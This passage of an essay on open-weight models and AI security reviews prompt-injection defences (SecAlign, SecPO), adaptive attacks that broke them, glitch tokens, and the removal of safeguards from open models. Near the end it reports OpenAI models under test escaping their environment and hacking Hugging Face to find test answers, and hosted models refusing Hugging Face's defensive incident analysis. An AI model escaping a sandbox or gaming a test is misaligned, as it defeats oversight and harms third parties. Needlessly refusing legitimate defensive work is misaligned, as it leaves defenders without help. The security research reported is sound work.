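more than the number of particles in the observable universe.

Activations are ordinary numbers, however, so a trainer can nudge them much like pixels. This is the idea of latent adversarial training, for which Rando and colleagues cite work by Casper and colleagues (2024) and Sheshadri and colleagues (2024). The trainer gives the model a harmful request and lets it compute as far as a chosen layer, which produces a list of activations, a. Using the gradient, the trainer then looks for the small change δ to those activations that does most to prevent a safe reply. The model finishes its computation from the altered activations, and the trainer adjusts the weights so that it gives the safe reply anyway. The goal has the same form as Mądry and colleagues' formula for images:

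min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, a + δ, y) ]

Here y is the safe reply and L measures how far the model is from giving it.

Suppose the detective-novel chatbot itself refuses by the rule of the probe described earlier, with weights of 0.5, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 2.5. A question about the culprit gives a total of 3, so the chatbot refuses. If the trainer may change each activation by 0.3, the total can fall by

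0.3 × (0.5 + 1 + 1) = 0.75

to 2.25, and the chatbot names the butler. Training can change the earlier layers so that such questions produce a total above 3.25, which survives the worst permitted change. Nobody had to find the words that would have lowered the total, so the method may protect against jailbreaks that no one has thought of yet.

Casper bases the case for testing models in this way on a principle from safety engineering. Engineers who expect 10-tonne lorries on a bridge design it to hold several times that weight, because they cannot foresee every load. Testers can't try every input to a language model either, but if they are allowed to alter its activations or briefly retrain it on a few harmful examples, they can put it under more strain than an API user can. A model that still refuses harmful requests will probably resist ordinary jailbreaks, because a prompt affects the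 later layers only through the activations. For an open-weight model, retraining is a realistic test, since anyone who downloads the model can do it.

Failing such a test is weaker evidence than passing it, because the altered activations may be ones that no text can produce. In that case, the trainer is defending against an impossible attack. Passing isn't conclusive either, because a real jailbreak may move the activations further than the ε the testers allowed.

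Sheshadri and colleagues reported that models trained in this way resisted jailbreaks better than models trained on adversarial text, and that the training took far less computation. Rando and colleagues, however, list the method among several ad hoc defences whose security nobody can quantify, and note that the original tests of some of these defences overestimated their robustness. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried a similar method against prompt injection, altering the numbers that represent each input token. It was faster than searching for adversarial text, but they did not find it effective.

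### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

Sizhe Chen of the University of California, Berkeley, and several co-authors have spent years developing a different defence against prompt injection on open models. Readers can follow it through several rounds of attack in the group's successive papers.

The work began with StruQ, which put the user's instruction and the untrusted material in separately marked parts of the input and trained the model to follow only the instruction. An attack that optimised the wording of the injection still succeeded more than half the time. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, suspected the attack worked because the training showed the model only good replies.

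Each of SecAlign's training examples therefore contains a good reply and a bad one. For the page with the lentil soup recipe, the trainer would start with the user's request for a summary and add an unrelated instruction to the page, such as "recommend a cookbook". The good reply summarises the recipe, and the bad one recommends a cookbook. No person has to judge which is better, because the good reply is always the one that follows the user's request.

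The trainer then uses a standard method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Let the odds be the probability that a model gives the good reply divided by the probability that it gives the bad one, and let r be the odds in the model being trained divided by the odds in the original model. Training minimises

−log( rᵝ / (1 + rᵝ) ),

where β is a constant, usually 0.1 in this work. The larger r becomes, the smaller the loss, so training makes the good reply more likely relative to the bad one. The comparison with the original model is meant to keep the new one from changing so much that it loses its abilities.

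In tests of the defence SecAlign on five models, no handwritten prompt injections worked, and the success rates of optimised ones were mostly below 10%. Chen and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the weights, which attackers on hosted models don't have. They concluded that the defence "generalizes well against unknown and yet-to-come attacks".

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta SecAlign*, applied an improved recipe to models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights and published both models, along with the code. They explained, "We believe open-source models are needed by the AI security community". Companies had already built similar defences into hosted models, but outsiders could not reproduce them without the code and data, or run gradient-based attacks on them without the weights. In one test with about 9,100 planted instructions, the recipe cut the attack success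 rate on the larger model from 88.4% to 4.8%. In the same test, attacks succeeded 14.8% of the time on GPT-4o and 54.3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Working with a larger model also exposed a serious fault in the original SecAlign recipe. A later version of the *Meta SecAlign* paper reports results on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks for AI assistants. After the original training, the 70-billion-weight model followed none of the planted instructions, but it also completed only 6.2% of the harmless tasks, down from 59.8%. Its failure to do most tasks may explain why it followed no planted instructions. The new recipe avoided this problem by using the model's own replies as training examples and varying where the planted instruction appeared. The model then completed 84.5% of the tasks and followed 1.9% of the planted instructions. In a simpler test, however, an attack that used the model's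 gradients still succeeded 47.1% of the time against the new recipe.

### SecPO and the attacks that broke Meta SecAlign

By October 2026, attackers who adapted their injections to the model's replies could defeat Meta SecAlign almost every time. Chen and colleagues traced this to two mistakes in its training and corrected both in *SecPO*.

One mistake was in the comparison with the original model, which is itself easy to hijack. Suppose the original model, given the page with the planted line, is four times as likely to recommend the cookbook as to give a plain summary, so its odds are 1/4. Partway through training, the new model's odds on the same page have risen to 100. DPO computes

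r = 100 ÷ 1/4 = 400,

which makes the new model look very secure. SecPO instead compares it with the original model's odds on the clean page, before anyone planted anything. If those odds are a million to one, then

r = 100 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.0001,

and there is still a long way to go. How strongly an example pulls on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + r⁰·¹), which is 0.35 for DPO and 0.72 for SecPO. The new formula therefore pulls about twice as hard on this page, and it does so most on pages where the planted instruction had the greatest effect.

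The other mistake was to train only on simple, fixed injections. SecPO uses adversarial training, with a language model as the attacker. The attacker proposes eight versions of an injection, the model being trained responds to each, and another language model scores the responses. The best version is the starting point for the next round, and after 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the trainer uses the strongest injection found. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end chips for a model with 8 billion weights. The team saved the injections and reused them to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B, with these results:

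| Test on Qwen3.6-27B | No added defence | Meta SecAlign | SecPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless AgentDojo tasks completed | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |
| Fixed AgentDojo injections that succeeded | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0% |
| AgentDojo cases broken within 800 adaptive attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| Simpler text tasks broken within 800 adaptive attempts | 100% | 93.7% | 13.3% |

Meta SecAlign had looked excellent against fixed injections, but the adaptive attacker succeeded in 63 of 80 cases, almost as many as the 65 for a model with no added defence. With SecPO, the attacker succeeded in seven. The stronger training attacks alone would not have achieved this. In the simpler text tasks, they reduced the attacker's success rate from 93.7% to 60.9%, and the new formula reduced it further to 13.3%.

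The injections that still worked against SecPO tended to present an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of 140 successful attacks on another benchmark, the assistant also completed the user's task, so a user might not notice anything wrong. The average cost of a successful attack on AgentDojo rose from $5.92 to $34.90, which is still very little for a criminal. Chen and colleagues do not think prompt injection is solved and expect that stronger attacks may defeat their model too. The first SecAlign's early results were also good but did not hold up, which supports their caution.

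A researcher could have done some of this work without the weights. The attacker needed only the model's responses, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service offered ordinary DPO by June 2025. But the service's customers could not have replaced the DPO formula with a better one.

### Odd tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-3

Open models have also helped researchers find weaknesses in hosted ones. A model first looks up an embedding, a list of numbers stored among its weights, for each token in its input. Tokens with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. In January 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were grouping the tokens of two open models, GPT-2 and EleutherAI's GPT-J, by their embeddings. According to their technical follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), the same strange tokens kept turning up near the centres of different groups. These tokens were also among the closest to the average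 of all 50,257 embeddings.

The usual explanation is that these tokens hardly ever appeared in the models' training text. Developers choose a vocabulary before training the model and may base it on a different collection of text, so a string that is common in that collection can be almost absent from the training text. Suppose all embeddings start close to (0, 0), and training moves "cat" to (3, 1), "king" to (−2, 3) and "soup" to (−1, −4). The average of these three is still (0, 0). A token that never appears in the training text stays near its starting point, and so near the average, and the model has not learned what to do with it.

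GPT-3 was available only through OpenAI's services, but it used the same vocabulary as GPT-2. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, whose title contains one of the tokens, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) describe trying the tokens on GPT-3. Some of the replies insulted Watkins. The replies also varied at temperature 0, where the same prompt should always produce the same reply. By 14 February, OpenAI had apparently fixed ChatGPT, although older models in its online test environment still behaved strangely.

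Others could then continue the research through the API alone. OpenAI had made its Instruct models by training earlier GPT-3 models further. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* describes how the tokens showed which earlier model each one came from, because the two reacted to the tokens in much the same way.

After OpenAI published the weights of GPT-oss, *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* used unusual embeddings in that model to infer what GPT-5, a related hosted model, was trained on. It concluded that GPT-5's training text included phrases from adult websites. One reader objected that the size of an embedding depends on many things and is weak evidence without further experiments.

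The GPT-3 case is good evidence for the critics, because outsiders found a flaw in a hosted model by examining open ones. About 50,000 short requests to the API would have tested every token without the weights, but the embeddings let researchers pick out the strange tokens before anyone had a reason to run such a test. OpenAI had the same information for years, yet the tokens still worked on its models until outsiders reported them. Researchers also used open models to find the direction in activations behind refusals, which helps people both study refusals and remove them.

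### CSET's survey of published research

These cases might be unusual, so Miller and colleagues looked at how researchers use open models in general. They reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned one of eight families of open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, and found 258 that used a model in a way that required its weights. In a separate sample of about 200 papers, they found 137 that used closed models. All but eight of these only sent prompts and studied the replies. Those eight fine-tuned OpenAI's older models, and the team had searched specifically for papers that did this.

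The survey divides what researchers did into eight kinds of use. Five were possible only with the weights.

| Use | Share of the 258 papers | Possible without the weights? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | Not counted | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | 67% | Partly |
| Examining the model's internals | 27% | Partly |
| Compressing the model | 27% | No |
| Other modifications | 16% | No |
| Continued training on large amounts of general text | About 8% | No |
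| Combining models | About 8% | No |
| Testing models on different hardware | About 1% | No |

The figure of 258 out of 550 is not the share of AI research that needs open models, because many of the other papers mentioned a model without using it, and the survey excluded papers that only prompted one.

The survey also can't show that open models led to better defences, because it counted methods and did not measure results. Most of the uses in the table have little to do with security. The security papers included attacks as well as defences. One team edited the layers of Llama 2 and Mistral that mattered most for safety, and reported that the edited models resisted jailbreaks. Another made pictures that let an attacker control a model's output more than 80% of the time.

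Some important security research in the survey did not require access to the model's weights. One team used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on a handful of harmful examples, which made its refusals much less reliable. Training on a large set of harmless examples also weakened them. The finding matters to every company that sells fine-tuning, and the service gave the researchers enough control to demonstrate it on a hosted model.

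### Hosted models that change without notice

Even when an API allows an experiment, other researchers may be unable to repeat it. Rando and colleagues complain that companies update hosted models without announcing it, and that outsiders often test a system of filters and other safeguards without knowing its parts.

Suppose a researcher finds in March that 40% of her attacks on a hosted model succeed. In April she adds a defence of her own and the rate falls to 25%. If the provider improved one of its filters in the meantime, she can't tell how much of the drop her defence caused. Testing with and without the defence on the same day would solve that problem, but someone who repeats the experiment a year later may still be attacking a different system.

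Dated model versions help others check results, and Chen and colleagues name the exact version of GPT-4o that judged the replies in their tests. But if a provider withdraws a version, nobody can check the results that depend on it. The services around a model change too. OpenAI revised its fine-tuning service twice while Miller and colleagues were working on their survey, and one revision halved the amount of data a customer could upload.

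Anyone who keeps a copy of an open model can test the same weights years later. This let the SecPO team compare three versions of Qwen3.6-27B under the same attack. The attack came from Nasr and colleagues' *The Attacker Moves Second*, but its code had not been published, so the team rebuilt it and asked one of the original researchers to confirm the result. The team published its version, which can test a defence on all 80 AgentDojo cases for under $200. The research still relied partly on hosted models, because the team used Google's Gemini models to write and judge the training attacks.

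### Defences built inside companies

One objection to publishing weights for defence research is that the best deployed defences did not come from outsiders with open models. Anthropic developed its constitutional classifiers itself, and the two models that withstood FAR.AI's tests in July 2026 were both hosted. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that companies keep their large-scale recipes for adversarial training against prompt injection proprietary. A company's staff can study the weights of its strongest model without publishing them.

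The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks that companies still depend on open research. His July 2023 blog post, *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks*, discussed jailbreaks that Zou and colleagues had developed on open models. The jailbreaks worked 87.9% of the time on GPT-3.5 but only 2.1% of the time on Claude 2. Schneier worried that people would use this result to argue against open models, and he thought that argument was terrible. He wrote that what researchers learn from inspecting open systems is "essential to learning how to harden closed systems". The post gives no example of a closed system that became safer this way, and the paper it discusses presents an attack.

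StruQ offers some support for Schneier's claim. Chen and colleagues describe the instruction hierarchy, a defence that OpenAI built into GPT-4o mini, as a generalisation of StruQ. The two are similar, since both train a model to give some parts of its input priority over others. But Chen and colleagues developed StruQ themselves, and their description does not establish that OpenAI got the idea from it.

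*SecPO* is better evidence that outsiders can do work of the same quality. When attackers had up to 800 attempts per AgentDojo case, its defended model was about as hard to hijack as OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5. If a company adopted the method, open research would have improved a closed model's security. But companies rarely explain where their defences come from, so a lack of documented cases is only weak evidence against Schneier's view.

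### From small open models to the strongest ones

Academic researchers mostly work with small models because they can afford to run them. Defences that work on small models may fail on larger ones, and sometimes a small model is too weak to test a defence fairly. *DefenseComposer* (2026) set out to include the smaller version of Meta SecAlign in a comparison of defences against prompt injection. The undefended Llama model it was based on completed only 2 of 40 harmless tasks, often because it failed to write its tool requests in the required format. No injections succeeded against it, with or without the defence. The researchers left it out of the main comparison because the model could barely use its tools, so a failed attack didn't show that the defence had worked.

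The fault in the original SecAlign recipe probably escaped notice for a similar reason. The training seemed harmless on small models answering simple requests because it damaged the ability to carry out long tasks, which those models lacked anyway. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* concludes that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. The foundation supports open-source projects and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the SecAlign case is a real example of the problem it describes.

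Other results carried over better. The injections that SecPO's attacker developed against an 8-billion-weight Llama model also helped protect Qwen3.6-27B, a model more than three times as large from a different company. They also improved a separate defence for models that reason before they answer, reducing the success rate of one adaptive attack from 86.7% to 34.4%. The improved Meta SecAlign recipe worked against fixed injections on models with 4 billion to 109 billion weights. All of these models are far weaker than the best hosted models, and only the companies that own the hosted models can currently test whether SecPO's training would protect them.

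## Whether the weights must be public

Testing whether SecPO's training would protect the strongest hosted models would require changing those models' weights. The result would be more convincing if someone outside the company ran the test, but the weights would not need to be public. People who argue for open models tend to merge the claim that researchers need white-box access with the claim that everyone must have it. Defences such as SecPO are good evidence for the first claim. The second also depends on what other ways there are to give researchers access, and on what attackers gain when a developer publishes the weights.

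### Ways to give researchers access

Developers and governments have several options besides publishing a model. One is a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders who report flaws to it.

| Option | How much researchers see | Independence from the developer | Who can take part | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public release | Everything in the weights | Full | Anyone with enough computing power | Attackers get the file too, and nobody can recall it |
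| Structured access | Whatever the agreement allows, up to the weights | Limited, because the developer picks the researchers | Chosen teams | Someone leaks or steals the weights |
| Remote access to activations | Activations, or results computed from them | Limited, because the developer runs the service | Possibly many vetted researchers | Users reconstruct parts of the model |
| Government testers | Whatever the law or the developer allows | Independent of the company but not of politics | A few official teams | Leaks, and findings that stay secret |
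| Company teams | Everything | None | Employees | The company keeps bad news to itself |
| Bug bounties | Usually only answers | Outsiders search, but the company judges what they find | Anyone the company admits | Low |
| Smaller or older models only | Everything in those models | Full | Anyone with enough computing power | Results don't carry over, and attackers get something to practise on |

Only publishing the weights gives deep access to people the developer has not chosen. This is the real advantage of publication for research, since a company has little reason to give its harshest critics such access.

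Remote access to activations looks like a good compromise, but it can reveal more than a developer intends. The toy network's answers alone don't show whether its weights are 3, −1 and 2 or 6, −2 and 1. Suppose the developer also lets researchers read the middle value, h. The input (1, 0) gives h = 3 and y = 6, so

w₁ = 3 and w₃ = 6/3 = 2.

The input (0, 1) gives h = −1, which is w₂, so two queries have revealed every weight. A real network would take far more queries because it is larger and its layers are not linear, but the developer would still have to limit what researchers can read.

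A safer service would keep the activations on the server. A researcher who wants to build a probe could upload labelled conversations, and the developer's computers would fit the probe and return only its error rate. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, point out that researchers can train a probe without seeing the activations. They also describe a proposal by the organisation OpenMined, in which researchers write their code using a mock-up of the system and then run it remotely on the real one. One researcher they interviewed thought outsiders could map which parts of a model matter without seeing any of the numbers, while another thought any such service would reveal a lot about the model's design.

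*Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) mentions another compromise, in which the developer publishes some layers of a model and keeps the others behind an API. It is still unclear whether anyone can make this secure and efficient enough to compete with ordinary hosting.

### What researchers say they need

Bucknall and Trager examined 66 papers on AI safety published since 2020 and interviewed 12 researchers. Of the 37 papers by company researchers, 26 studied only models built by their own organisation. Of the 18 by academics, one did so, while ten used open models and five used an API. Bucknall and Trager started from the publications of five AI organisations and added work that cited them, so their sample probably over-represents research close to the companies, but the gap in access between the two groups is still very large.

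Seven of the interviewees, all at universities, said that access often decided whether a project went ahead. One described the difficulty of studying how a model keeps track of what x and y stand for in a conversation. GPT-4 did this easily, but EleutherAI's 20-billion-weight model could not do it reliably, so there seemed little point in studying how it did it. The main objection to releasing only smaller or older models is that they may lack the abilities researchers want to study. Today's open models can presumably keep track of x and y, but the same problem recurs whenever hosted models gain an ability that open models lack.

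Researchers who measure what models can do mostly needed only the models' answers, while those working on interpretability needed to read and change almost everything inside a model. For robustness research, which includes work on adversarial attacks, Bucknall and Trager identified output probabilities, fine-tuning and gradients as essential for at least some projects, though only seven of the 66 papers were in this field.

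They recommend that developers offer a "research API". Trusted researchers would get more information about each model, output probabilities, versions that stay available, fine-tuning, and families of models that differ in size or training. Researchers who showed a need would get more control over fine-tuning, which might be enough to replace the DPO formula as SecPO did. But the core features they list do not include gradients or activations, so a service limited to the core features would not give enough access for latent adversarial training or most interpretability research.

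The developer would also remain in charge. Bucknall and Trager suggest that an independent board could decide who gets access, and that the most sensitive access could come with a confidentiality agreement. They acknowledge that such conditions could limit what researchers publish. This is a serious drawback for work on defences, because with image classifiers, people often learned that a defence didn't work only after other researchers attacked it.

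### Access arrangements in 2026

Several arrangements from 2026 let outsiders use a model early or with fewer restrictions, which is different from letting them examine its activations. Anthropic gave selected organisations this kind of access to Mythos 5. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber Program lets approved security teams use its models for defence (OpenAI, 2026). After an accident in July, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, to assess how its models had behaved. They were to publish the terms of their engagement along with their findings, which would let readers judge how free the assessors were.

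President Trump signed an order in June that lets the US government get access to certain models in the 30 days before their release, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. In August the White House showed companies a framework for testing such models. The framework is voluntary and covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Open models are exempt, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026). Xinhua adds that the government might still review an open model later if its abilities improved sharply.

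Testing before release matters most for a model that nobody can withdraw afterwards, so the exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds unless open models remain much less capable than hosted ones. Outsiders also cannot tell how closely the testers examine a model. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported in September that the government had still not published the testing framework.

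### The case for release

The strongest claims for openness as security come from LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets for AI. LAION sent the European Parliament two open letters in 2023, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act. LAION's *A Call to Protect Open-Source AI in Europe* (2023) argued that researchers and authorities can audit open models, identify their risks and develop countermeasures. It also asked for public supercomputers on which European researchers could study open models "under controlled conditions with public oversight". That request fits structured access quite well, since such a public laboratory could also study a closed model if the developer agreed.

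LAION's *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (2023) went further, calling open source the "gold standard" for AI security. The letter compared open models to Linux, which programmers all over the world inspect and repair, and described them as "inherently safer" than closed ones for the same reason. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) similarly objects to the idea that "Secret is safer", arguing that closed systems hide mistakes and frustrate regulators.

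Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that public weights make experiments repeatable and allow studies that a hosted model's safeguards would interfere with, though answering many questions also requires the training data.

Kapoor and colleagues assess open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add beyond what people could already do with closed models and older technology. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 swindlers can already write convincing messages with a search engine and a hosted model, and an open model raises the number to 53. The marginal risk comes from the three additional swindlers. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found that six had left out or only partly completed some step of this comparison.

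They made the comparison for two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, partly because defenders can run the same searches. The marginal risk was considerable, in their judgment, for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because users can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person and easily get round its safeguards.

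Those judgements date from February 2024, and models have become much better at hacking since then. The marginal risk of publishing a model's weights also rises as the safeguards on its hosted version improve. In FAR.AI's test, Grok 4.5 was so easy to jailbreak that publishing its weights would have added relatively little to what an attacker could get from it. Claude Fable 5 withstood the same test, and publishing its weights would have removed that protection.

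### The case against release

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, accept that openness has so far done more good than harm for most software and AI. They expect this to change for some very capable models, which might help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and they recommend that developers not open such models, at least initially. Anyone who has the weights can disable the safeguards or train the model in dangerous new skills, with nobody monitoring how they use it. Developers can publish a corrected version, but they can't make anyone use it, and people who want to exploit a flaw have good reason to keep the old one.

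Kapoor and colleagues counted Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks among the six incomplete studies, although they noted that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. Seger and colleagues wrote in 2023 that existing models were arguably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks. This was harder to argue by 2026, when *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cited warnings from leading closed-model developers that their models may be crossing critical thresholds.

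However, the best open models are only a short time behind the best closed ones, which weakens the case against release. If a rival will publish an equally capable model within months, a developer that withholds its own gains about as much time as Howard expected OpenAI to gain by withholding GPT-2.

### When publishing a flaw helps defenders

LAION's comparison with Linux assumes that people who find a flaw can also fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe examined this assumption in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), after both sides of the dispute over GPT-2 had borrowed ideas from computer security. Publishing a flaw gives attackers and defenders the same information, so the effect depends on what each can do with it.

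Publishing a flaw in ordinary software usually helps defenders more than attackers. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers might also have found the flaw without help. So there is a reasonable case for publishing a flaw once the software's maker has had time to prepare a patch.

Publishing a flaw helps defenders less when the flaw is hard to fix, as it often is with locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. He knew of no simple and fully effective remedy except to stop using master keys, which would have meant replacing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Publishing instructions for making a virus is even worse if no vaccine exists, because defenders can do very little with them.

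Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse often exploits weaknesses that are hard to fix, more like flaws in physical locks than bugs in software. For example, criminals had used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, and a software patch can't change that habit. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that, in a significant share of cases, publishing AI research would do more to help misuse than to prevent it.

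They were writing mainly about weaknesses in society, but their reasoning also applies to weaknesses in models, where it is awkward for advocates of release. Once a jailbreak of a hosted model is reported, the provider can block it for all users at once, as Anthropic did with the technique that Amazon found, whereas every existing copy of an open model remains vulnerable. Publishing flaws therefore helps defenders most when the model is not public. Publishing a flaw that nobody can repair still warns people not to rely on the model.

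Researchers sometimes defend publication by saying that someone else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe want them to set this aside and ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is a good rule for people who can expect others to follow it, but it is less useful to an American company whose competitors in China, such as Z.ai and Moonshot AI, publish strong models regardless.

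Attackers can also use public weights to learn about hosted models. In its 2024 review *Public Safety*, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, found that experiments on open weights help researchers prepare for previously unknown attacks. It also found that these experiments can show attackers new ways to exploit closed models, because open models are easier to manipulate and can share properties with closed ones. NTIA gave the example of a jailbreak discovered on the open model Llama 2 that also worked on GPT-4 and Claude.

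Attackers now seem to gain less from practising on public models, because the attacks they develop there transfer less reliably to hosted ones than they used to. But if a company published its hosted model, or perhaps even a smaller version trained in the same way, attackers would have a much better target to practise on than they do today.

### Weights that nobody can recall

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than 3 million downloads a month. If OpenAI discovered a similar problem in that model, it could stop distributing the file but could not recall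 copies already downloaded.

Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. Deleting a separate filter is trivial, and removing refusals trained into the weights doesn't take much longer. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, including five that other researchers had modified to be more robust. They made all 21 comply with harmful requests while largely preserving the models' general abilities, meaning each lost at most a tenth of its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning.

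According to Hossain and colleagues, papers often report that a model's refusals survive thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training, where each step adjusts the weights once. When other researchers attack the best of these models, the refusals survive only several hundred steps. The original tests were too weak, as were the original tests of defences for image classifiers.

People remove safeguards outside laboratories too. Casper found about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that users had altered to remove their safeguards. The number doesn't measure the harm that followed, since some users may just have been tired of unnecessary refusals. The harm is clearer for image models, where Casper and colleagues report that altered open models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic sexual images of children.

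The researchers involved still do not think open models should disappear. In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, Sirisha Rambhatla, who worked on *TamperBench*, calls open models "essential to AI research and accountability". Casper says it is hard to overstate how much safety research they make possible.

### Filtering the training data

A more promising way to protect an open model is to keep dangerous knowledge out of it from the start. Suppose a developer wants to release the chatbot about detective novels for download. Refusal training would not stop anyone willing to retrain the chatbot, because the culprits' names would still be in the weights. But if the developer removed the last chapter of every novel and every review that gives away an ending from the training text, the chatbot would not learn the names in the first place.

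Casper took part in a study that filtered information about biological hazards out of a model's training data. The resulting model resisted harmful retraining about ten times better than models protected by earlier methods applied after the main training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents.

Results elsewhere have been mixed. Casper and colleagues cite a test on gpt-oss in which filtering didn't work. They interpret the evidence as showing that filtering works when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering, but not when they target a narrow topic or a general tendency, such as rudeness or a willingness to answer harmful requests. Hacking may be the hardest case, because defenders and attackers need nearly the same knowledge.

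Even when filtering succeeds, users can supply what the developer removed. If a mystery novel was filtered out, someone who owns a copy can paste the last chapter into the chatbot and ask who did it. NTIA quotes the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which reported that less than a month after the release of Evo, a biology model, someone had trained it further on data about a class of viruses that infect humans. The center concluded that a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous ability is "far from final". Filtering still helps, because a user then has to know what is missing and where to find it.

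*Towards European open digital ecosystems*, by the think tank CFG, proposes letting developers open a model to the degree that they have shown it to be safe, with restricted channels for the most capable models. For this to work, the safety tests would have to measure what a model can do after someone has removed its refusals. Testing the refusals themselves would be of little use, since all 21 models in *TamperBench* lost them.

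### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face staff used an open-weight model to analyse a break-in at the company after hosted models had blocked their requests. NVIDIA cites this break-in in favour of open models, though the benefit did not come from studying the model's weights. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the blocked requests contained large numbers of real attack commands, and the open model was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The staff finished in hours what would usually take days, and no passwords or other secrets in the records left the company.

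Hugging Face did not name the models that had refused. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

The intruder turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills with some of their safeguards turned off. The models found a way out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Keeping the weights private did not prevent the break-in, because the models carried it out while running on OpenAI's own servers.

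Many people drew broad conclusions. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, told Forlini in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026) that these models had let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that openness "casts sunlight on technology and ultimately makes it safer". Hugging Face's own statement more modestly advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, and added, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models."

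Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to read records, then fixed flaws in ordinary software that processes uploaded datasets. The case therefore supports open models as tools for defenders, but it does not show that defending models requires public weights.

It is a good argument about tools, though. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which should prevent similar refusals by OpenAI's models in future. But a company may lose valuable time if it hasn't joined such a programme before an attack, and even members must send their secrets to a provider. Providers can vet a few hundred researchers much more easily than every hospital, school and small business that might need to investigate a break-in. The need for widely available tools is therefore a stronger reason to publish weights than the need for research on defences. It doesn't require publishing the strongest models,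 since GLM-5.2 was good enough to reconstruct an attack by several models, one of which was more capable than any OpenAI had released.
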